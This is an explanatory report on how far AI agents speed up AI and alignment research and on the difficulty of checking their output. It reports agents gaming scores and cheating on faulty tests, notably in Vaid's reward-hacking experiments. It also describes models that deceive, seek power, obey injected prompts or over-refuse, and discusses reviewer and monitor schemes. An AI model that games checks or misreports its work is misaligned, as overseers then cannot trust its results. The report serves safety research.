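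METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and reviewing internal data. They measured progress by the scores of successive models on a combined scale of many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, in the main analysis, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

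Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, individual researchers' productivity must have much more than doubled. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses METR's result to estimate that researchers get about ten times as much done. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two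 matter equally and the compute for experiments stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, to between four and nine times its previous level. Cotra then raises the estimate because new ideas are getting harder to find. The result is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff have informally reported from the company's internal models.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Once he counts that extra compute separately, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Compute also makes a large difference in Greenblatt's formula, where doubling the pace of research takes an uplift of 3.5 if compute for experiments is unchanged, but only 2 if that compute doubles as well.

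Working backwards also magnifies any error in the benchmark figure. With compute unchanged, the same formula converts METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 into an uplift of 2.1 to 6.5, and the 1.4 from the wider set of models into 1.8. A tenfold uplift is possible, but it requires Cotra's further assumptions. The agreement with informal self-reports adds little support, given what METR's trial found about such reports.

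### Which tasks agents finish

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than people's total working time. Since 3.1 workdays are about 25 hours, the August figure is roughly equivalent to one agent running day and night for each person.

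Running time is a poor measure of output, because an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds more running time than one that fixes a bug in ten minutes. OpenAI also reports that a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once. That count uses each day's peak and includes agents started by other agents, so a researcher may reach four with one instruction.

A drop in requests for help is more persuasive evidence. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Agents seem to have saved time for both the person with the problem and the colleague who would have solved it.

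OpenAI also estimates how often agents finish a research task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise doesn't measure the agents' improvement alone.

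Suppose a researcher spends half an hour briefing an agent on a three-hour task and checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. At a success rate of 23%, the task takes an average of 2.8 hours, which barely justifies using the agent. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours, and the researcher gets 1.4 times as much done. This calculation is pessimistic because a failed attempt often leaves something usable, and a short correction can fix it. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data involved at least one human intervention.

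Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. On the same assumptions about a three-hour task, a researcher would be 2.7 times as productive at the first task but only 1.1 times as productive at the second. Two teams in the same company, using the same agents, could therefore see very different productivity gains.

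### Safety researchers

It is unclear whether safety teams gain more or less from AI than other teams, as Chan and colleagues noted in 2026. This is partly because safety research has no equivalent of the benchmark scale that METR used at Anthropic. A company can use benchmark scores to tell whether its models are improving faster, but it has no accepted way to measure how much faster its safety research is progressing.

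According to OpenAI's November figures, contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, grew by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area the company tracks. OpenAI attributes the growth to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of a July security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The figure measures how much effort people put into safety, so it doesn't show whether agents helped them get more done.

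METR's survey comes closest to measuring the gain for safety researchers, because METR is a safety organisation and its own staff took part. They reported a smaller gain in value than any other group METR examined. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff know about the early-2025 trial and correct their estimates for it, which would mean that everyone else's answers are too high. The staff may also have overcorrected. Alternatively, their work may include fewer tasks on which AI helps a great deal, in which case the low figure would be evidence about how much AI helps with safety research.

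Anthropic gave METR's evaluators free use of its models during their investigation at the company, and they used the models mostly for data analysis, which agents do well. But the evaluators also had to interview staff and decide what the evidence meant. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to reconcile, and faster analysis doesn't resolve that uncertainty.

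Kwa counts redone statistics as barely useful, and for many projects they probably are. But in the study of deceptive reports, scoring the transcripts a second way could reveal that the model had only learned to be vague. A team that used to skip such checks because they took a week might now run them routinely and reach fewer wrong conclusions. Counting code or finished projects would miss that benefit.

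Most nonprofits and universities can't use the internal models behind the twelvefold gains that Anthropic staff report. For safety researchers outside the companies, the survey's figure of 1.4 to 2 times is probably a better starting point, although it dates from the spring of 2026 and agents have improved since.

Among researchers with the same agents, the uplift depends on how they spend their time. If coding becomes eight times faster and nothing else changes, Kwa's Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 4.3 for an engineer who used to spend 70% of the week on code, 1.9 for a researcher who spent 30%, and 1.2 for a theorist who spent 10%.

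## How well do agents do safety research on their own?

The productivity gains measured so far came from people working with agents. In April and August 2026, Anthropic published two experiments in which agents came up with ideas, tested them and decided what to try next on their own. Anthropic calls these agents automated alignment researchers. Both experiments used tasks that a program or benchmark can score without human judgment.

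### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to train AI systems that have more knowledge than they do, and some of the example answers people provide will be wrong. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem. A weak AI model labels the training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model is trained on those labels. The stronger model can end up better than the weak one because it already has knowledge that the weak one lacks. The difficulty is getting it to use that knowledge instead of copying the mistakes.

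Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the teacher's accuracy, *S* is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and *C* is the accuracy the student would reach if trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better of two chat replies 60% of the time, and the student would pick it 80% of the time after training on correct labels. A method that gets the student to 65% using only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 5/20, or 0.25.

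*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) used this chat task with two small open models, one about eight times the size of the other. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

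Each agent had its own workspace, where it could train models and analyse the results. It sent its predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned a PGR, and it shared findings and code with the other agents. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as looking at the student's internal computations or giving some training examples more weight. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, but according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they still reached almost three times the human score. The agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a small test of an idea before committing to a full training run.

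One of the agents' methods trained the student on the half of the data whose labels looked most trustworthy, and the student reached a PGR of 0.75. Among other signals, the method checked whether the teacher had given the same label to examples that the student represented similarly internally. Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien", although they found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive. Several of the agents' successes came from directions the researchers had expected to fail.

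The comparison with the two researchers gives the agents an advantage. At eight hours a day, the researchers would have worked for 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they tuned existing methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions, and the best score from hundreds of attempts at the same test questions is partly luck.

Performance on new tasks is therefore better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to judging mathematical answers and computer code, changing only their settings. The better method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Its code score was still about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

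Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the training system for its commercial models. The score rose by half a point, which was within the margin of error. Wen and colleagues identify the method as one that had reached 0.78 on the chat task, well short of the top score, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and Anthropic's own summary both describe it as the winning method. It needs the model to have clear preferences between two replies, and Sonnet 4's were too weak to correct the labels, though the researchers had tried only one simple way of asking for them. The test shows that a good laboratory result may not carry over to a commercial model, but it doesn't show whether the agents' best method would have.

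### Ten alignment failures

Weak-to-strong supervision is a stand-in for a future problem. The August experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, instead used ten faults that models already have. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours.

The agents worked on small open models. In each round, an agent read about earlier methods and its teammates' results, then wrote a short paper describing the method it wanted to try. It had to write the paper before seeing the method's results, so that it couldn't make up a rationale afterwards. Another model compared the paper with the code. If it approved, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it for scoring. Agents were not allowed to train the small model on a stronger model's answers, since it might then merely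 imitate the stronger model's good behaviour.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when results are uneven. For example, a method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of only 40%. If a method fails to improve the result on even one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

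The agents improved the model on all ten failures. Human researchers submitted ideas for seven of them.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by agents' best method | Gap closed by best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 68% |
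| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | No ideas submitted |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 23% |
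| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | No ideas submitted |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | No ideas submitted |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. They then applied one of the leading methods for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement held.

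They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and another grades the resulting conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. This is the cleanest test of the ten methods because nobody used Petri scores to choose them. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, but sometimes by much less than on the benchmarks. On deception, the Petri score fell from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way to the best possible score, while the same method had closed 82% of the benchmark gap. A method from the middle of the rankings did just as well on Petri, so the agents' later work on deception raised the benchmark scores without measurably improving the Petri score. On prompt injection, the Petri score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, in line with the benchmarks.

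The methods that improved the model's behaviour may also have weakened its general abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly did so, but with a few hundred questions per test they could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow exact instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) therefore write in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a revised version of the paper, that the methods "largely" preserve general ability.

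In both experiments, agents sometimes tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. The researchers disqualified the attempts they caught and tested methods on data the agents had not seen. In August, they also had another model read the agents' code and logs.

### Larger and commercial models

The hidden tests used models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two longer searches on open models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. In each, twelve agents worked for a week on ten failures at once. Both models improved on all ten, and fixing one failure rarely made another much worse. The average Petri score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger. But the agents found the best method for the larger model 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later attempts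 did better.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of the company's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training examples. Anthropic reports that the best set, which contained only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

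This is more encouraging than the failed test on Sonnet 4, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. The agent spent 60 hours improving the model's score on one Petri audit, and the 65% comes from that audit. Anthropic's own training also has to address many problems the audit doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would survive the further training a commercial model goes through.

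### Thirty human ideas

The 28 human researchers in the August experiment had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea, trained the model with it three times and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to outscore the best human idea.

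That average includes three failures where no human idea earned a valid score above zero. For reward hacking and social bias, every human idea scored zero. For power seeking, the only human idea did too much damage to the model's general abilities to count. On the other four failures, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

A zero doesn't necessarily mean that an idea was bad, since a method scores zero if even one benchmark fails to improve. On social bias, the agents took 6.7 hours to produce a valid score above zero. An agent that scored zero could see which benchmark hadn't improved and try again, whereas the human researchers had to describe the training objective and the data without ever running the method. Few researchers work like that, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

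The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. Luck of that size could account for much of the agents' 14-point lead on deception, but not for a result of 67% against 10% on jailbreaks. Anthropic illustrates the deception result with a wider gap, 85% against 20%, which compares the average of the agents' best results over several runs with the average of all six human ideas.

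On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were very similar. Both started from the observation that the small model could answer factual questions correctly but contradicted those answers under pressure, and both trained it to give the same answer in either case. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict everything. In this case, at least, the agents seem to have done better by testing many variations of an idea that a person also had.

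### Starting from a human idea

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they start from a human idea. In 30 runs, the agents received one of the human ideas and had to implement it faithfully before changing it. They could abandon it after a fair trial if something else clearly worked better. In 30 matching runs, the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores.

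Giving each of the five agents on a team a different human idea didn't help either. In seven runs on jailbreaks, these teams explored more widely at first, but within about 20 methods their work was no more varied than that of teams whose agents all started from the same idea.

This comes close to measuring what one more researcher adds when agents are already working. A researcher who contributed up to eight hours of thought about how to fix a known failure added nothing measurable to the result, so the agents were a substitute for that kind of contribution.

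The experiment doesn't show that the agents could do without any human ideas, because all 60 runs began with a survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on a technique from a 2023 paper. Chen and colleagues also tested agents without internet access. Those agents closed 29% of the gap on sycophancy with the survey and 21% without it, but each version ran only once, so the difference could be chance. Researchers may still help the agents by publishing new techniques, even if suggesting variations on known ones doesn't help.

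In April, it had helped a great deal when people gave the agents different starting points. Perhaps Opus 4.8 needs less help than Opus 4.6 did, or perhaps the literature on the August failures points so strongly to certain methods that agents arrive at them from any starting point.

### Outside the two experiments

Both studies came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Wen and Kirchner worked on both. The code is public, but no outside group appears to have published a replication of either.

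Outside evidence covers smaller parts of the research process. *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes a test of how well models plan experiments. Seven models saw the main finding of a safety paper and had up to 64 guesses at its further experiments. Between them, they found all eight hidden experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another. The most capable models did no better than some weaker ones. The test used only four papers, and a model that missed the published experiments may have proposed others just as good. Still, it suggests that agents' success at improving a score is weak evidence of how well they would plan a study without a score.

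Some other areas of safety research do have scores. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the April study, points out in *Alignment is not solved* that automated audits can measure the alignment of commercial models and researchers can measure progress on control by having AI models attack the safeguards. Where no measure exists, Leike suggests writing a list of criteria, letting agents optimise for it, and refining it until they can no longer meet the criteria by taking shortcuts.

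Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on conceptual alignment research. Leike's approach would be hard to apply there because it would require criteria for a good argument that a very capable system is safe, and working out those criteria is much of what conceptual researchers are trying to do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) treats even interpreting ordinary test results as hard to supervise, because people may not notice when an agent draws the wrong conclusion about a model's safety.

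### The work that people still did

In both experiments, agents took over proposing and testing methods, which is most of what an empirical researcher does once a project has a clear goal. People had already chosen the failures and built the tests, which took a good deal of work. In April, the researchers removed patterns from their data that would have let a model guess the labels. In August, before accepting a benchmark, they read roughly 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers. For each failure, they also had to find a model that still had enough room to improve.

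The usefulness of the agents' work depended largely on the choice of benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 12%. With all three benchmarks, the agents found a method that closed 79% of the gap overall. Adding a human idea about how to fix the model made no difference.

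People also had to decide what counted as a good result. A model can look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones, so in the week-long searches Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model refuse too much. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method had an overall score of 48 but failed this check, and the best method that passed scored 22. Without the check, the agents would have delivered a less useful model because it scored higher.

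Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Agents may take over some evaluation design too. But in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of agents that create benchmarks, people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with the ideas. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI can suggest ways to turn a vague worry into a precise question but can't yet judge whether the question captures the worry.

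A good benchmark is also more useful when agents are available. A small human team might try a handful of methods against it in a month, while five agents can try 150 in two days. Such agents are a multiplier for researchers who can turn a newly discovered fault into a test that is hard to cheat.

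## Does checking agents' work become the bottleneck?

After five agents have tried 150 methods in two days, somebody has to find out which ones work. Suppose a person needs two hours per method to read the code, look through some of the trained model's answers and compare both with the agent's report. Checking all 150 would then take 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks for one person. Keeping pace with the agents would require 19 full-time checkers.

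Most teams would probably check only the ten methods with the highest scores, which takes 20 hours. But methods that exploit a loophole in the scoring program also score highly. If eight of the 150 methods (5%) do this, they could easily be eight of the top ten. A random sample gives a fairer idea of how common such methods are, but if 25 of the 150 were faulty, a sample of 15 would still have a 6% chance of containing none of them.

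Checking can also use up the time that agents save within a single project. In the 40-hour project, agents cut execution from 20 hours to 2.5. If judgment and checking grow from 20 hours to 37.5, the project takes 40 hours again.

| Hours of judgment and checking | Uplift if execution is eight times faster | Uplift if execution takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 25 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
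| 30 | 1.23 | 1.33 |
| 37.5 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

Once checking takes 30 hours, faster agents help very little. Making execution instantaneous would raise the uplift from 1.23 to 1.33, while saving five hours of checking would raise it to 1.45.

Checking could easily grow this much. Agents would let the team studying deceptive reports train eight comparison models instead of one. If each of the seven extra models took two and a half hours to check, they alone would add 17.5 hours of checking. The team would finish no more studies than before, although each study would rest on better evidence.

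At OpenAI, agents already do far more than their users could follow closely. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Spending one minute checking for every ten minutes of running time would take a researcher about four and a half hours a day. In September, OpenAI predicted that the tasks hardest to automate would take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main limits on progress.

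### Judging the result or the researcher

People can evaluate research by examining its output, as a journal referee does, or the process that produced it. Carlsmith expects evaluations of automated alignment research to mix the two. To examine the process, researchers could test an agent on questions whose answers they can check, then work out whether it is likely to do as well on questions whose answers they can't. If they could establish that it is, they wouldn't have to read every result.

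Empirical research is easier to judge than conceptual research, because another team can repeat a deception study or test whether its conclusion holds for a different model. Reviewers can't check conceptual research this way. AI can help them by pointing out flaws, but Carlsmith is unsure how much this can help. He finds it hard to imagine average crowd workers judging new research in string theory, even with AI's help.

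He takes some comfort that companies face the same difficulty in other fields they want to automate, including making models more capable. They therefore have commercial reasons to solve it, and until they do, it slows their capabilities work too. The comfort is limited, since mistakes may do less harm in those fields. Companies might also automate improving AI long before they automate science in general, which would leave too little time for alignment research.

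Checking doesn't have to hold up the agents. Carlsmith describes an arrangement in which automated research continues while people evaluate it as it appears, stepping in only if they find a problem. But agents may build on a mistake before anyone finds it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day. Unlike a sign error, a doubtful interpretation isn't unmistakably wrong even after someone notices it.

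### Mistakes that reviewers miss

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that even if agents aren't trying to sabotage alignment research, undetected mistakes in their work could lead a company to believe that a dangerous model is safe.

Before releasing a model, a company needs an overall estimate of how likely the model is to be pursuing hidden goals. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would mean giving the model a real opportunity to do serious harm. Researchers instead rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or measurements of the model's internal computations, and somebody has to judge what good results on them imply. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgment about it is systematically flawed. Some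 tasks without clear criteria are easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though few could define exactly what makes it show one.

Human researchers misjudge such questions too, but Bowkis and colleagues think agents' errors will be harder to catch. Training agents on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people rarely would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model under study. A reviewer used to human colleagues might not think to check file names. Reviewers may also have to hurry because agents produce so much work.

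Even if every study is sound, people can go wrong when they combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that a model is safe but share an assumption about how models behave. To put numbers on this, suppose the company starts out thinking there is an even chance that the model has hidden goals, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if it has none. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, and the risk falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers show nothing. The risk is then

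0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%,

or about fifty times as high. An eleventh paper with the same assumption would leave it at about 5%. A researcher who tested the assumption, and reduced the chance that it is false to 2%, would bring the risk down to 1.1%. Once agents can supply any number of similar papers, such a researcher contributes far more than another paper does.

In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Safety researchers may not be able to correct a mistaken assessment in time, because the company may release the model based on it.

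Bowkis and colleagues argue from general principles and a few examples, and do not measure how often reviewers miss agents' errors compared with human ones. As a counterpoint, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents leave extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit than a person's. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which human employees would be unlikely to accept. Logs can help a reviewer discover that an agent dropped inconvenient data, but they help much less with deciding whether an honesty test measures honesty at all.

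### What a software company did

Software companies have already had to cope with more output than their staff can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews before they take effect. By April 2026, active developers were each producing 2.1 times as many as in early 2025. The company's total had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer.

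The company kept up by relying less on human review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of changes also grew, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved about twice as many without comment. Human review still caused delays, and AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to acceptance.

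Even so, developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes than before. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers were good enough to replace it. But he and his colleagues conclude only that quality didn't suddenly collapse, because the share of reversals doesn't capture undetected defects or code that will be hard to maintain.

Human attention was scarce at this company, but it didn't limit output to what people could check. A safety team could relax its standards in the same way, but it would get less warning if that was a mistake. Customers complain when a change breaks a product, and developers then reverse the change. A study that wrongly concludes that a model is honest breaks nothing, so the error doesn't show up in the team's record of reversals.

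Public code from AI developers shows a similar decline in review among the heaviest users of agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,100 code repositories from 224 organisations. The human review rate was about 80% for changes that showed no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. But for people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

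Evidence about the quality of agents' research, as opposed to their code, is mostly anecdotal. The Rundown AI reports that researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November study criticised agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". Even worthless output takes up researchers' time, because someone has to read it to find out that it is worthless.

### Ways to check with fewer people

The obvious remedy is to have AI models review the work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in one of its 17 experiments on how cheating spreads between agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task properly. In the main experiments, which used one OpenAI model, 7% of agents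 cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

When an AI reviewer decided what to accept, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated too. If the reviewer were equally good at catching the new cheats, it would probably reject all 59, and a team that mainly wants to keep bad work out of its results would lose only the agents' time. Deleting rejected work from the record might prevent that loss too, and Vaid proposes testing this.

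The reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it checked, so a shared model doesn't necessarily mean shared blind spots. But its job was easy because the rule was explicit and the violations were visible in the code. In the deception study, no line of code breaks a rule, so a reviewer would have to notice that the scoring program counts vague reports as honest.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see. When agents were told that code counts as accepted once it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that message. Hidden tests can also save time. A person who spends a week building one and uses it on 150 methods spends 16 minutes per method instead of two hours. But a hidden test can have the same flaw as the visible one. If both count vague reports as honest, a model that has learned to be vague passes both.

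Another safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers record their method and their criterion for success before they see any results. Suppose a dataset contains no real effect, and an agent runs 20 independent analyses on it, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the agent had to name one analysis in advance, the chance would be 5%, and a checker would have one analysis to examine instead of 20. A person or another model still has to compare the plan with what the agent did, because agents don't always follow written instructions. Vaid's agents cheated despite an explicit rule. In Anthropic's August experiment, another model made this comparison.

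In mathematics, a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, however long it is, and would reject one that depended on a sign error. People then only have to read the statement of the theorem and decide whether its assumptions fit the AI system they care about. That can be difficult, but it takes much less time than following the proof. The method is of little use for the deception study and most other empirical safety research because their conclusions aren't theorems.

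Researchers have also proposed splitting a difficult question into parts that people can check. In one version, called debate, two AI systems argue over a claim until a person needs to judge only one disputed step. Bowkis and colleagues object that some parts will still require judgments on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a normal one. Splitting can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but someone then has to put the parts back together, and if the parts share an assumption, the problem of the ten papers arises again.

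Vaid's results suggest that a team should also prevent agents working on different parts from seeing one another's mistakes. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent for each part takes few resources, but agents lose some of what they would learn from each other's work.

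The results come from programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the initial cheat. The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. For violations this clear, choosing a different model may help more than adding reviewers.

### More checkers or better ones

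Anyone checking agents' research has to read code and transcripts well enough to see what an agent did, and know enough statistics to distrust the best of 150 scores. Many engineers and scientists can do that, but fewer can think of another explanation for a result that looks right, or notice that a set of studies depends on one untested assumption. Those skills take detailed knowledge of how models behave and how researchers train them. Alignment is also a young field, and Carlsmith points out that it has few experts who could give agents feedback.

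Adding checkers can make up for a lack of skill only if they make different mistakes. If two checkers each notice 60% of flaws, independently of each other, together they notice 84%. Three notice 94%. But if they all learned the field from the same papers and overlook the same flaws, ten of them still notice only 60%. Extra checkers are useful for catching slips, such as a mislabelled graph or a bug in a script. To find an assumption that all the checkers share, a team needs somebody more skilled, or at least somebody with a different background.

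Extra checkers also need time to do the job. The number of reviewers at the software company rose by half, but most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment.

The timing of a check also matters. In Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated after a warning from an honest agent if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted. People might react differently, but a scoring program in research is also easier to correct before 150 methods have depended on it. This favours putting an experienced person on the test's design, even if less experienced people read the results.

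Automation may affect the supply of good checkers as well as the demand for them. Chan and colleagues expect that agents could free researchers from routine work, leaving more time for oversight. But researchers who stop writing code and running experiments themselves may lose the detailed understanding they need to notice errors, so a team with more time for checking could still have fewer people who can do it well.

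If tasks can be scored automatically, a team may need only a few people to build and maintain the tests, however many methods the agents try. When the results have to support a judgment about whether a model is safe, agents make another capable checker more valuable, as long as the organisation refuses to act on findings nobody there understands. If it accepts them anyway, as the software company accepted changes that no person had reviewed, checking is no longer a bottleneck and much of the demand for checkers disappears.

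## Can AI supply research judgment too?

Research leads and skilled checkers are valuable because agents supposedly leave the judgment to people. The prediction that researchers will move up from writing experiments to choosing which ones to run holds only if AI can't soon make those choices too.

Research judgment covers several kinds of decision. Before the study of deceptive reports began, somebody had judged that deception by AI systems is a serious risk. The team then picked deception as its problem, turned a vague worry about dishonesty into a definition, and chose which comparison models to train. If a company releases a model because of the study, somebody has to take responsibility for the release. AI has progressed much further on some of these decisions than on others.

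### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the choice of experiments separately from coding. The researcher, either a model or a human expert, describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, the same one for every researcher, runs it and reports the results, and the researcher then chooses the next experiment. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one chip or 120 hours in total. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and each has a numerical score.

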